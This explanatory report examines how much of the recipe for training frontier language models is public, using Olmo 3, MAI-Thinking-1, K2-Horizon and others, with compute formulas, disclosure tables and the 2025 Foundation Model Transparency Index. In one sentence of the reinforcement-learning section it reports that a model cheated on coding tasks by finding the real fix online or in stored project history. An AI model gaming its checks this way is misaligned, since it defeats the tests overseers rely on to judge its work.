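# How much know-how for training frontier language models is public, and what that means for release and proliferation policy

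## What does it take to train a frontier language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Almost all current models use the transformer, a basic design that Google researchers published in 2017. Training sets the model's weights, or parameters, which are the billions of numbers that fill in this design. A frontier model is a language model at or near the highest general capability at a given date. The Claude, GPT and Gemini families are the usual examples.

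Developers publish only part of what they know about training. A training recipe is the full set of choices that turns data and computing power into a given model: architecture, data mixture, settings, order of stages and infrastructure. Know-how is broader and includes everything a team must know to carry out the recipe, whether or not anyone has written it down.

### The stages of training

Language models are trained in stages. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), each stage adds a particular ability and can have its own dataset and measure of error. Few developers publish figures for every stage. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, did so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Olmo 3 is well below the frontier, but larger models go through broadly the same sequence.

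Data collection comes first. As Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues report in *Olmo 3* (2025), the team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Simple rules threw out spam, adult sites, pages of garbled or repetitive text and everything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Two thirds of those were exact copies of something else. Once near-copies had gone too, 9.7 billion documents remained, about one in 26 of the original pile. Software then graded them by topic and quality, and the team had to decide how much of each kind to use. It trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and fitted a statistical model to the results to predict the best blend. The best pages could go in as many as seven times. With scientific papers, code and mathematics added, the outcome was a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens. (A token is the unit a model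 reads and writes, a word or part of a word.)

Pretraining, usually the longest stage, takes in that mix and a model whose weights are random. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the training program compares this guess with the token that really follows, and every weight shifts slightly in the direction that would have made the guess better. In symbols, training looks for the weights Θ that maximise

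Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ),

the summed log-probability of each token uᵢ given the k tokens before it. Nobody has to label anything, which is why ordinary web text will do. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo read 8 million tokens between one adjustment and the next, so its 5.5 trillion tokens came to well over 600,000 adjustments. What comes out is a base model. It has picked up grammar, facts and a good deal of programming, but give it a question and it may carry on with more questions, since a list of questions is a perfectly plausible piece of text.

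Mid-training continues the same exercise on a smaller, higher-quality dataset. For Olmo 3 this was 100 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the pretraining amount, weighted towards mathematics, code, question-and-answer pairs and worked reasoning. The team screened candidate datasets by training briefly on half candidate data and half web text, then comparing the result with a run on web text alone. The full stage raised the model's average on a set of mathematics tests from 48.4 to 69.7 and on coding tests from 29.8 to 39.7. Averaging the weights of two separate runs contributed a little to these gains. The team then trained the model on another 100 billion tokens to extend the length of text it can handle from 8,192 tokens to 65,536, but the mathematics average fell to about 61.

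The remaining stages, called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant or an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model is trained on prompts paired with good answers, about 2.25 million of them for the large Olmo. Other models, including DeepSeek's R1, wrote most of these answers, so this is a case of distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The resulting model replies to a request instead of merely continuing it. Olmo 3's "Think" version also writes out its reasoning before it answers.

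The next stage is preference training, which uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In the classic method, people pick the better answer, a second model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the second model. Reinforcement learning is trial and error in which each attempt is scored and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Olmo 3 instead used direct preference optimization, which skips the second model and the trial and error and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer.

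For mathematics and code a computer can do the marking. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the final number or runs the code, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. In one common method each attempt gets the value

A = (R − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

where R is its reward. Suppose two attempts out of eight are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight succeed, or all eight fail, there is no difference between them to learn from, so much of the craft lies in finding problems of the right difficulty. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong school mathematicians, the large Olmo scored 66.2 per cent after fine-tuning, 70.7 after preference training and 72.5 after reinforcement learning. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning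 on 224 chips took it to 78.1.

The order of these stages varies. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes starting reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning the model on worked reasoning. Developers also differ on when to extend the length of text a model can process. Meta did it before mid-training for Llama 3.1, Alibaba did it after mid-training for Qwen 2.5 and 3, and GLM 4.5's developers did it after supervised fine-tuning.

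### Counting the computation

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate for pretraining:

C = 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards from the error to a correction for every weight takes about twice as many, which adds four.

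"Active" matters because many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters in total but uses 35 billion for any one token, and its main pretraining run covered 30 trillion tokens. So

C = 6 × (35 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The same sum for the large Olmo gives about 1.1 × 10²⁴, a sixth as much.

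The formula leaves out the computation needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. It covers only one successful run, not the experiments that came before it. It also fits reinforcement learning poorly, because the model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them.

### Chips, data, algorithms, engineering and staff

Chips are the most visible input. The large Olmo took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, from the start of training to the evaluation of the first finished version. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million, at a rental price of $2 per chip-hour. The estimate excludes the earlier research in which the team developed the training recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

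Preparing data takes money and labour, even when the data is free on the web. For example, the Olmo team's crawler gathered 238 million PDF documents, of which 108 million remained after conversion to text, the removal of private information and other filtering. Algorithms are the training methods, such as the rule for updating the weights or for scoring a group of attempts. They are the input closest to pure knowledge and the easiest to describe in a paper.

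Training takes engineers who can keep the chips busy. At the speed the Olmo team reports, 1,024 chips should process 5.5 trillion tokens in about 32 days. The pretraining run took the equivalent of 40 days because of crashes, restarts and other problems. Even an experienced team lost a fifth of its chip time this way. Training also takes many people, and the Olmo 3 paper has 67 authors, 30 of them core contributors.

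So a team could know how to train a model and still lack the means to do it. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Puro-2B* about models whose developers have released the whole recipe. They estimate that repeating the pretraining of SmolLM3-3B, a small model from Hugging Face, would cost about $719,000 in computing, and they describe such releases as "open to the world but out of reach" for poorer laboratories. But they also trained a 2-billion-parameter model on gaming graphics cards for less than $6,900 by carefully choosing the hardware, number formats, data order and update rule. Knowledge can evidently replace much of the spending, but not all of it, since an investment firm provided the cards and, by the formula above, their run was nearly 400 times smaller than the one in the worked example.

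### The forms know-how takes

Principles, such as "remove duplicates before training" or "let a program mark the answers", are the easiest kind of know-how to pass on. Each fits in a sentence, and a competent team can start applying it the same afternoon, but nearly all of the work will still be ahead of them.

A detailed recipe also gives specific numbers. For the large Olmo, these include a peak learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 6 × 10⁻⁴, after a warm-up of 2,000 steps. Such numbers are harder to reuse than principles because they depend on one another. The smaller Olmo used half that learning rate, which its developers call unintuitive and attribute partly to the larger model's bigger batches of text. Anyone who copies the learning rate but changes the batch size may get a worse model without knowing why.

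Working code answers many questions that a paper leaves open, and it can also make training faster. When the Olmo team moved supervised fine-tuning from one of its codebases to another, it processed data eight times as fast, though a paper would have described the two methods in much the same way. But code is suited to the hardware its programmers used, and Luo and colleagues had to adapt an existing training system before it would run well on their gaming graphics cards.

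Datasets and logs are even harder to share. They are large, and data often comes with legal restrictions. The Olmo team found that an existing collection of rewritten mathematics pages raised test scores, but Meta's Llama models had done the rewriting, and their licence restricted the collection's use. The team rebuilt it with a different model. Logs are also valuable because they can record failures that a paper leaves out. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026), one of Olmo 3's developers, lists Meta's 2022 model OPT among the key models for research and points to the training logbook that Meta published with it.

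The last requirement is tacit knowledge, the skill and experience that people have but documents don't capture, so the evidence for it is indirect. The Olmo team writes that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is less developed, so it had to find good settings by repeated runs. For supervised fine-tuning, it tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 chips for 36 hours, and someone had to choose those four. The team also built a private test by hand to get a feel for how the model behaved after a round of data filtering. A paper can report which setting worked best, but it is much harder to write down how to guess which settings are worth trying. A team on its fifth model presumably wastes fewer runs than a team on its first.

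### Weights, and three kinds of release

The model itself consists of its weights, which are separate from the recipe for producing them. The large Olmo's weights are 32 billion numbers, which at two bytes each make a file of about 64 gigabytes, small enough for a laptop's disk. Anyone with the file and a suitable machine can run the model, and can modify it with further training, without knowing how to filter web pages for training data. Someone with the complete recipe but no weights must first train the model, which takes a thousand chips and two months. The weights are unusable without the architecture, so the two have to be released together, but the weights reveal little about how the model was made. Nobody can fully recover the training data or the abandoned experiments from them.

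Releases therefore differ in what they include. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's service or a partner's. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, but the developer may withhold everything else. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3, Alibaba released the finished model but not the base model it was built from. An open-recipe model, such as Olmo 3, comes with its weights, its training data or a way to rebuild that data, and the code and settings, so that others can repeat the training.

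Terms for openness vary. Lambert uses "open source" for what Luo and colleagues call open-recipe, and the Olmo team prefers "fully open". Lambert also treats openness as a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models somewhere in the middle because Nvidia releases much, but not all, of their training data. A company can also publish a long account of its training without the weights, or the weights with almost no information about the data, so a model's label doesn't reliably show how much of its recipe is public.

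## How much of the recipe has been published?

Microsoft AI has published an unusually detailed account of how it trained MAI-Thinking-1, a closed model. Its 109-page technical report, released in June 2026, covers nearly every stage of training, often down to individual settings. Customers can use the model through Microsoft's Foundry cloud service, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, but the company does not offer the weights for download. The model is a good test of how much a developer can disclose about training while withholding the weights.

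*Kimi K3* (2026), a launch post published the following month by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is nearly the reverse. It gives a release date for the weights but leaves the details of training for later. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* notes that Moonshot had not yet disclosed its training datasets or methods, although it had already published two changes to the architecture. A technical report came out with the weights later that month.

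A few developers publish almost everything. In November 2026 the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, in Abu Dhabi, released six models, 380 intermediate versions, logs of 58 training runs, 21.6 terabytes of training data and 17 code repositories, all listed in *K2-Horizon* (2026). (The name is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2.) By the formula in the previous section, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model on 22 trillion tokens took about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two thirds of the figure for MAI-Thinking-1. Open recipes therefore now cover training runs much larger than small experiments.

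### Architecture

Architecture is the most public part of the recipe, since every open-weight release has to include it. Even for its closed model, Microsoft AI gives enough detail for a competent programmer to write the network from scratch. The network has 78 layers and represents each token as 6,656 numbers. Every second layer contains 512 experts, eight of which process any given token. In five of every six layers, a token can draw only on the 512 tokens before it, while in the sixth it can draw on the whole text. This saves a great deal of computation on long documents. Because a token's experts may be on other chips, the network compresses the token to 3,072 numbers before sending it to them, which reduces the data sent between chips.

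Much of this comes from other developers' papers. The attention pattern follows Google's Gemma 3, the compression step comes from Nvidia, and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is one OpenAI released. The K2 Team likewise took the depth and width of three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and the layout of its experts from DeepSeek.

The Microsoft report also explains a fix that no diagram would show, the kind that engineers otherwise learn from a bad training run. At the start of training, attention layers do little more than average all the earlier tokens. Tokens then look alike, and the network sends too many of them to the same experts. In the team's illustration, the busiest expert received about four times the average load. The team set the output of the attention layers to zero at the start, so that their influence grows gradually, and the busiest expert's load fell to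 about 1.6 times the average.

### Deciding which changes to keep

A description of the finished network leaves out the designs that the team tried and dropped. What Microsoft does publish is its method for choosing, which it calls a scaling ladder. The team trains a series of models, from 365 million active parameters upwards, with the same number of tokens per parameter each time. It then fits a curve to the results:

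L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here C is the cost of training and L is the model's error on test text. E is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, while A and α set the height of the curve and how fast it falls. Next the team trains models with one change. Suppose one of them costs C′ and ends with an error of L′. Turning the curve around gives the cost at which the old design would have reached the same error:

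C(old) = ((L′ − E) / A)^(−1/α)

The efficiency gain is C(old) divided by C′. A gain of 1.3 means the old design would have needed 30 per cent more computation to do as well. The team repeats the comparison at several compute budgets because many improvements shrink as models grow. Each change it accepts becomes part of the baseline for the next test.

Whether a design change counts as an improvement depends on how the team measures efficiency. In one comparison, it put experts in every layer, with one expert shared by all tokens, instead of in every second layer. The change gave a gain of 1.03 when measured in arithmetic operations but scored only 0.82 when measured in time on Microsoft's own hardware, and the team rejected it. A laboratory with different chips might reasonably decide the other way, so copying the team's decision is riskier than copying its method.

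Outsiders also lack the measuring instrument. The error L combines nearly 40 test collections, most of them private, in fixed proportions:

score = 0.5 × code + 0.175 × science and engineering + 0.175 × mathematics + 0.1 × general knowledge + 0.05 × multilingual text

Vendors wrote some of the material to order, and other parts come from inside Microsoft. One test consists of the source code of Microsoft's training system. The team trusts this test because no other model can have trained on that code. A rival could build similar tests, but they would miss different things.

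Perhaps the most useful result in this part of the report is a failed prediction. Developers usually choose data mixtures by testing them on small models, assuming that the better mixture for a small model is also better for a large one. With an earlier generation of the model, the team compared a mixture heavy in science with one that was about half code. The science-heavy mixture led on science at first, as the small tests had predicted, but after about 20 trillion tokens the code-heavy mixture was ahead on science too. The team's explanation is that two high-quality but repetitive sources, which made up 11.8 per cent of the science-heavy mixture, helped small models, but a larger one had little left to learn from them.

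Each of those models had 23 billion active parameters, so by the usual formula the two runs together took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as pretraining MAI-Thinking-1. Readers can learn the lesson without repeating the runs, although the two sources aren't named.

The K2 Team took a similar precaution, choosing its data by the scores it predicted for full-sized models rather than the scores that small models achieved. But it ended up with a mixture dominated by web text, about 10 trillion tokens of it synthetic, while Microsoft settled on 55 per cent code and kept text written by language models out of pretraining. Both teams explain their choices, but a reader can't tell from either report whether one team would have done better with the other's mixture, given its own hardware, goals and tests.

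The list of successful changes is also incomplete. Microsoft's design became 1.69 times as efficient between the second and fourth generations of the model, and its report has a table of the main differences. The team notes that the table covers only changes that mattered for infrastructure, and that other changes contributed to the gain.

### Data

The data processing is easier to copy than the data itself. Microsoft's own crawler collected about 1.2 trillion web pages. Rules against adult, pirated and otherwise unsuitable material cut these to 794 billion, and removing exact copies cut them to 423 billion. Removing near-copies left 73.4 billion English pages and 116.5 billion in other languages. A quality model then filtered out the worst 70 per cent of the English documents, and further rules removed more. For pages with formulas, the team wrote a separate extraction program because the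 standard tool tends to lose equations. A language model helps with this extraction but can only keep or delete passages, not rewrite them.

The final proportions are public too:

| Source | Share of the 30 trillion training tokens | Average number of readings |
|---|---:|---:|
| Code | 54.6% | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 15.8% | 2.17 |
| General web text | 14.9% | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | 5.4% | 5.28 |
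| PDF documents | 4.7% | 0.53 |
| Books and journals | 3.1% | 1.65 |
| Other multilingual text | 1.6% | 0.06 |

A value of 0.55 means that the model saw only about half of the available web text. Mathematical text is so scarce that the model saw it more than five times, and the team capped any dataset at eight repetitions.

This description is much more detailed than a summary, but it is still incomplete. Microsoft withholds the full list of datasets and providers "for privacy, legal, safety, and competitive reasons". It bought some of the data under confidential agreements, and its web crawl and its detector for machine-written text are proprietary. An outsider could apply the same steps to Common Crawl, from which Microsoft kept 24.2 billion of roughly 300 billion pages, but would end up with a different dataset.

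Most open-weight developers publish less about data than this. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), for a time the most detailed account of a model at that scale, gave a mixture of about half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17 per cent code and 8 per cent multilingual text, but did not identify the sources. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model covers architecture and engineering at length but describes its 14.8 trillion training tokens only briefly. Developers who build on open-weight models also disclose little about their data. Cursor, a coding software company, trained its Composer 2 model on top of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, and *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the added data only as "a large code-dominated data mix".

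Open-recipe developers release the training data itself, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face named the public datasets it used and gave their proportions for each stage of an 11-trillion-token run. The K2 Team published its pretraining corpus, including 4.46 terabytes of mathematical solutions and dialogues and 3.28 terabytes of material on reasoning about code. For mid-training and post-training, it released the programs that generate the data. Readers can use the same method but may not get the same examples, since language models rarely produce identical text twice.

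### Optimiser and settings

Microsoft used AdamW, a standard optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), and the report gives its settings in full. The learning rate rises to 2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 12 billion tokens, then falls along a smooth curve to a tenth of that. Each update uses 134 million tokens, so the 30-trillion-token run took about 224,000 updates. The report also specifies which calculations use 8-bit numbers and which need 16 or 32 bits for accuracy. Anyone with a suitable training system could enter these values directly.

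The reasons for two unusual choices are at least as valuable as the numbers. Many teams let the learning rate fall to a hundredth of its peak. Microsoft stopped at a tenth because the model then did better after reinforcement learning, a benefit that pretraining results alone would not reveal. The team also used dropout, switching off a random 15 per cent of each layer's output during training. It describes such a high rate as non-standard, but kept it because it improved results on the ladder.

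Published settings from different laboratories agree on some points and conflict on others. DeepSeek-V3 has about as many active parameters as MAI-Thinking-1 and peaked at almost the same learning rate, 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, but used less than half as many tokens per weight update. The Kimi Team replaced AdamW with its own optimiser, MuonClip, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining with no spikes in the error. Microsoft saw spikes early on, mostly in coding data and when too many tokens went to a few experts, and let the run recover without intervening. The K2 Team never lowered the learning rate during pretraining, except for its smallest model. Instead, it averaged the last few versions of the weights, which has much the same effect.

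A newcomer has at least three documented ways to train a good model. These are enough to avoid the worst mistakes, but the newcomer would still need to run experiments to combine them.

### Chips, crashes and training software

The report gives a less complete account of what went wrong with the hardware. Microsoft pretrained the model on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 chips at one site in Arizona, and achieved 90 per cent "goodput", the ideal duration of the run divided by its actual duration. The report doesn't give the run's length, but if the 51 hours of overhead were the missing tenth, the run took about 510 hours, or three weeks. Of the 51 hours, 18 were lost to running more slowly than expected, 14 to standing still, and 6.5 to repeating work done since the last saved copy. The report doesn't itemise the other 12 or so.

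Microsoft's team lists common causes of interruptions, such as failing machines, unstable network links and exhausted memory, but doesn't count each one, so someone planning a large run can mostly learn what to monitor. Meta published counts for Llama 3. In 54 days on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and traced more than three quarters of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A planner can use those numbers to budget for spare machines.

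Microsoft instead describes its procedures. It tests new machines alone, then with their rack, and sometimes across racks before they can join a run, and repaired machines must repeat the whole process. The company found several racks with fewer than 16 healthy machines and kept them out of large jobs. It also made training repeatable, so that two runs with the same settings and hardware produce identical weights. This slows training somewhat but helps engineers tell a system fault from ordinary randomness.

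The company has not released the software that does all this, but the report describes at length the design of its training framework, YOLO ("You Only Launch Once"), and its reinforcement-learning system, Rocket. The company needed more than 20 optimisations to keep the chips at about 20 per cent of their rated speed as the model grew. An experienced group could use the description as a plan, but it would have to write and debug the code itself.

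Other developers have released comparable software. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure after shaking up* (2026), Moonshot published fast attention code, a library for communication between a model's experts, and tools for running many agents at once. The K2 Team released its whole training framework and reinforcement-learning system. Even closed systems rely partly on public code. Rocket generates its text with SGLang, an open-source program, and *GLM-5* (2026), a paper from Chinese developers, thanks the SGLang community in its acknowledgements.

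Small contradictions in the Microsoft report show why code matters. The table of training phases gives 150 billion tokens for the last stage of mid-training, while an appendix gives 140 billion. For reinforcement learning, the list of settings gives 128 as the total number of attempts at each problem, but in the description of Rocket the system makes 16 attempts and then "an additional 128". Neither discrepancy would ruin a model, but readers with only the PDF have to guess at details they could check in a minute with the configuration files.

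### Reinforcement learning for mathematics and code

The public knew little about how to train a model to reason at length until January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 paper showed how to do it by having a program score groups of the model's attempts at a problem. The paper also reported that scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of possible steps had not worked for the team. But DeepSeek did not release the training data or code.

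Microsoft's procedure builds openly on DeepSeek's. It uses the group formula from the previous section to calculate a value A for each attempt, and it started with the prompt template from the R1 paper. The model had no worked reasoning to imitate, so it had to learn from its own attempts that long reasoning helps.

For each problem, the system first makes 16 attempts. If between 5 and 80 per cent succeed, it samples the full group of attempts, and it trains on the problem only if the group's success rate is between 10 and 80 per cent. Attempts are limited to 8,000 tokens at first, and the limit doubles in stages to 128,000, because long, unfocused attempts don't help a weak model.

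The team then had to stop the model from changing too fast. Let r be the new probability of a token divided by its probability when the model made the attempt. With Microsoft's settings, the training objective for each token is

min( r × A, clip(r, 0.4, 2.5 + k) × A )

where "clip" holds r between the two limits. For a token in a good attempt, raising r beyond 2.5 + k brings no further reward. The number k moves between 0 and 2.5. When the model's choices become too uniform, k rises by 0.25 a step, which lets unlikely tokens gain ground faster, and when they become too random it falls again. The formula leaves one dangerous case open. If an attempt is bad and its tokens have nevertheless become far more probable, r × A can be hugely negative, and the team saw such cases wreck training runs. A second limit caps r at 50 in every case.

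Early training runs still collapsed, and the report describes a remedy. The damage was often in the weights many steps before anyone could see it, so returning to a copy saved before the collapse might not undo it. Instead, the team collected about a million successful attempts from the later part of the run, fine-tuned a fresh copy of the mid-trained model on them, and resumed training from there. Attempts from a range of good versions of the model worked better than attempts from the last version alone. Including a variety of problems mattered more than including many solutions to each one.

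All of this is detailed enough to copy, but the problems used for training are harder to reproduce. Microsoft assembled more than 5 million questions with checkable answers from textbooks, academic documents, forums, competitions and vendors. For software engineering, it started with 102 million pull requests, which are proposed changes to code on the public site GitHub. About 4.87 million met the first criteria, an AI agent built working test environments for 2.08 million of those, and 265,617 passed every later check. The report explains each step, including how the model cheated, for instance by looking up the real fix online or finding it in the project's stored history. The team had to erase everything after the relevant date. But the company does not offer the environments for download. It also gives the size of its largest reinforcement-learning job, 4,864 chips, but not the total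 computing power used by all the jobs.

Developers also differ in how they combine skills. Microsoft trained three specialist models (one for science and competitive programming, one for agent work, and one for helpfulness and safety), then fine-tuned a single model on their outputs. The K2 Team trained five specialists for its largest model, merged their weights in minutes, and then did a final round of fine-tuning. Post-training took 13.3 days in total, according to its report, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning. The Kimi Team instead describes a joint stage in which one model learns from both real and simulated environments.

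### Helpfulness, safety and style

To judge qualities such as tact, which no program can check, Microsoft trains a second model on human preferences and adds AI judges that score answers against written criteria. The report describes several ideas worth borrowing. The team shows the preference model a group of answers side by side and rotates their order so that none benefits from always coming first. An unsafe answer gets the lowest possible reward, however well it reads. The team had found that a simple average of the scores was inadequate, because the preference model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8 per cent of answers that broke the safety policy.

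The report omits most of the material behind these ideas. Several vendors supplied the human judgements, and the report doesn't give their number. It prints extracts from the style guide, such as minimal use of emojis and no flattering introductions, but not the full guide or the prompts for the judges. Two teams could follow this section faithfully and still produce assistants with quite different characters, because the character comes from the examples and the criteria.

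Developers also publish many results from tests of their finished models. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) breaks down its comparisons by type of question and type of writing, with wins, losses and ties for each. Such tables help a buyer choose a model, but they are less useful to someone who wants to build one unless the test questions are also public.

### Courses, lectures and talks

A student no longer needs to assemble all this from papers. Stanford's course *Language Modeling from Scratch*, whose lectures and assignments are online, has students write a tokenizer and a transformer, speed up the code, fit scaling curves, filter web pages and apply reinforcement learning to mathematics. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has taught the same material to a much larger audience in free videos where he writes a small GPT line by line. His nanochat, released in October 2025, is about 8,000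 lines of code that take a small model from raw text to a working chatbot for around $100 in rented computing.

These courses contain few secrets, since their methods were already in papers and a nanochat model is nowhere near the frontier. They add a clear order and working code. A beginner who reads 20 papers will find inconsistent notation and no indication of which ideas are out of date, but with working code they can check whether the model learns. That can save a newcomer months. It helps a professional team much less, because the team already has people who can write such code.

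Practitioners' accounts of whole projects go further. Hugging Face followed SmolLM3 with *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), which runs to more than 200 pages and covers the decisions behind the model as well as the results. It also describes a mistake that forced the team to restart training. After a trillion tokens, the team found that chips sharing the work of a layer had all started from the same random seed. A conventional paper would probably have had room only for the corrected setting.

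Staff at closed laboratories occasionally share similar material in talks. In a conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025, members of the GPT-4.5 team described a rare error in a basic summing function that had caused several seemingly unrelated problems. They also guessed that five to ten people could now retrain a model like GPT-4. Outsiders learn from this that strange symptoms may share one mundane cause, and that a second attempt needs far fewer people than the first. The team did not disclose any architecture, data or settings.

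Information on how to manage training is even harder to find in papers. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the structure of the leading training teams a closely guarded secret. Its recommendations include keeping the core team small, expecting some runs to fail, and not forcing every colleague's contribution into the final model. They draw partly on off-the-record conversations with laboratory leaders, so readers can't check them.

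The same article is more reliable on Tülu 3, a post-training project at the Allen Institute, because its author worked there. The project ran from mid-July to 21 November 2024 and kept between 100 and 600 chips in use. The team evaluated about 1,000 model versions, including competitors' models. Around 80 per cent of the experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, and only a handful used the largest, with 405 billion. The team probably spent most of its working hours on data. Technical reports rarely include these facts, which would help a manager plan a budget. Interconnects also estimates that two to four focused engineers could apply the finished recipe, compared with more than 20 authors on the original, and that pushing the frontier takes ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

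### Disclosure by stage

The table grades the MAI-Thinking-1 report and lists where outsiders can find more.

| Stage | Disclosure in the report | Main gaps | Fuller public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Enough to copy | Many rejected designs | Open-weight models, with working code |
| Scaling experiments | Method: enough to copy | Private tests, some successful changes | Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon |
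| Pretraining data | Outline, with exact proportions | The data, names of datasets and providers | Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon |
| Optimiser and settings | Enough to copy | Configuration files, most failed settings | Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and K2-Horizon |
| Hardware failures | Outline | Number of each kind of failure | Llama 3 for counts, the SmolLM3 playbook for case histories |
| Training software | Outline | The code | K2-Horizon, parts of Kimi K3 |
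| Reinforcement learning for mathematics and code | Method and settings: enough to copy | Problems, test environments, total computing power | Olmo 3; K2-Horizon for code and data-generating programs |
| Helpfulness, safety and style | Outline | Human judgements, full policies and style guide, prompts for the AI judges | Olmo 3, for preference data |
| Organisation of the team | Missing | Who decides, how staff and chips are divided | Tülu 3, in outline |

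## What do developers withhold, and how do they differ?

The developers of most leading closed models publish far less than Microsoft did for MAI-Thinking-1, though some used to publish more. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's parameter count (175 billion), layer count (96), learning rate and batch size, and the same details for seven smaller models. It also gave the data mixture, which was about 60 per cent filtered Common Crawl, 22 per cent web pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16 per cent books and 3 per cent English Wikipedia. OpenAI trained the model on 300 billion tokens, so the formula C = 6ND gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the figure in the paper. But OpenAI never identified the two book collections, known only as Books1 and Books2, and it did not release the weights.

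OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights but described its architecture in the paper. *Comprehensive Analysis of Transparency and Accessibility of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and other SoTA* (Sapkota, Raza and Karkee, 2025) dates the company's turn to a closed approach to that model, but wrongly lists the architecture among the things it restricted. OpenAI stopped describing how it built its models only with GPT-4, in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report consisted mostly of test results and safety work, and left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset and training method. OpenAI gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but didn't say whether it was more worried about rivals or about people who want to misuse a model.

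Google DeepMind also became more guarded. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the laboratory had introduced stricter vetting and more paperwork for anyone who wanted to publish. The scientists said the aim was to protect the laboratory's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers on strategic subjects now face a six-month delay. One researcher, quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, could not "imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now". These details come from staff accounts, not a published policy. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration among DeepMind employees in London over legally binding limits on what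 they can say.

Many AI companies have never published much research. John Ioannidis of Stanford and his colleagues examined all 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. More than half had never led a scientific paper or preprint, according to a Chinese news report, 许 (2026), *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40 per cent of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria. The researchers didn't count blog posts or company technical reports, where developers often describe their models, so the result understates how much these companies have disclosed.

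The same news report gives a commercial explanation. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas points out that a drug company can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent, while an AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance. Google patented parts of the transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta says nobody paid Google for it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

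*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, chips and methods. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover what happens after release, including usage policies and protection for whistleblowers.

Seven companies wrote their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI, researchers searched public documents and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. Two people scored each answer independently. They agreed 89.4 per cent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised scores by almost ten points on average. A company can therefore score low either because it keeps secrets or because it made little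 effort to respond.

The average score was just under 41, against 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. The fall in the average is hard to interpret because the team rewrote the test, keeping only nine indicators unchanged, adapting 36 and adding 55. It also raised the standard. For example, a company could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities in the broadest terms, such as "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for.

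Differences between companies are more informative because all of them faced the same new test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also records that Anthropic lost five points and Google six, while OpenAI lost 14 and Meta 29. Some earlier disclosures also disappeared. In 2024 AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed that it had used 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train its model, but a year later it no longer gave a figure.

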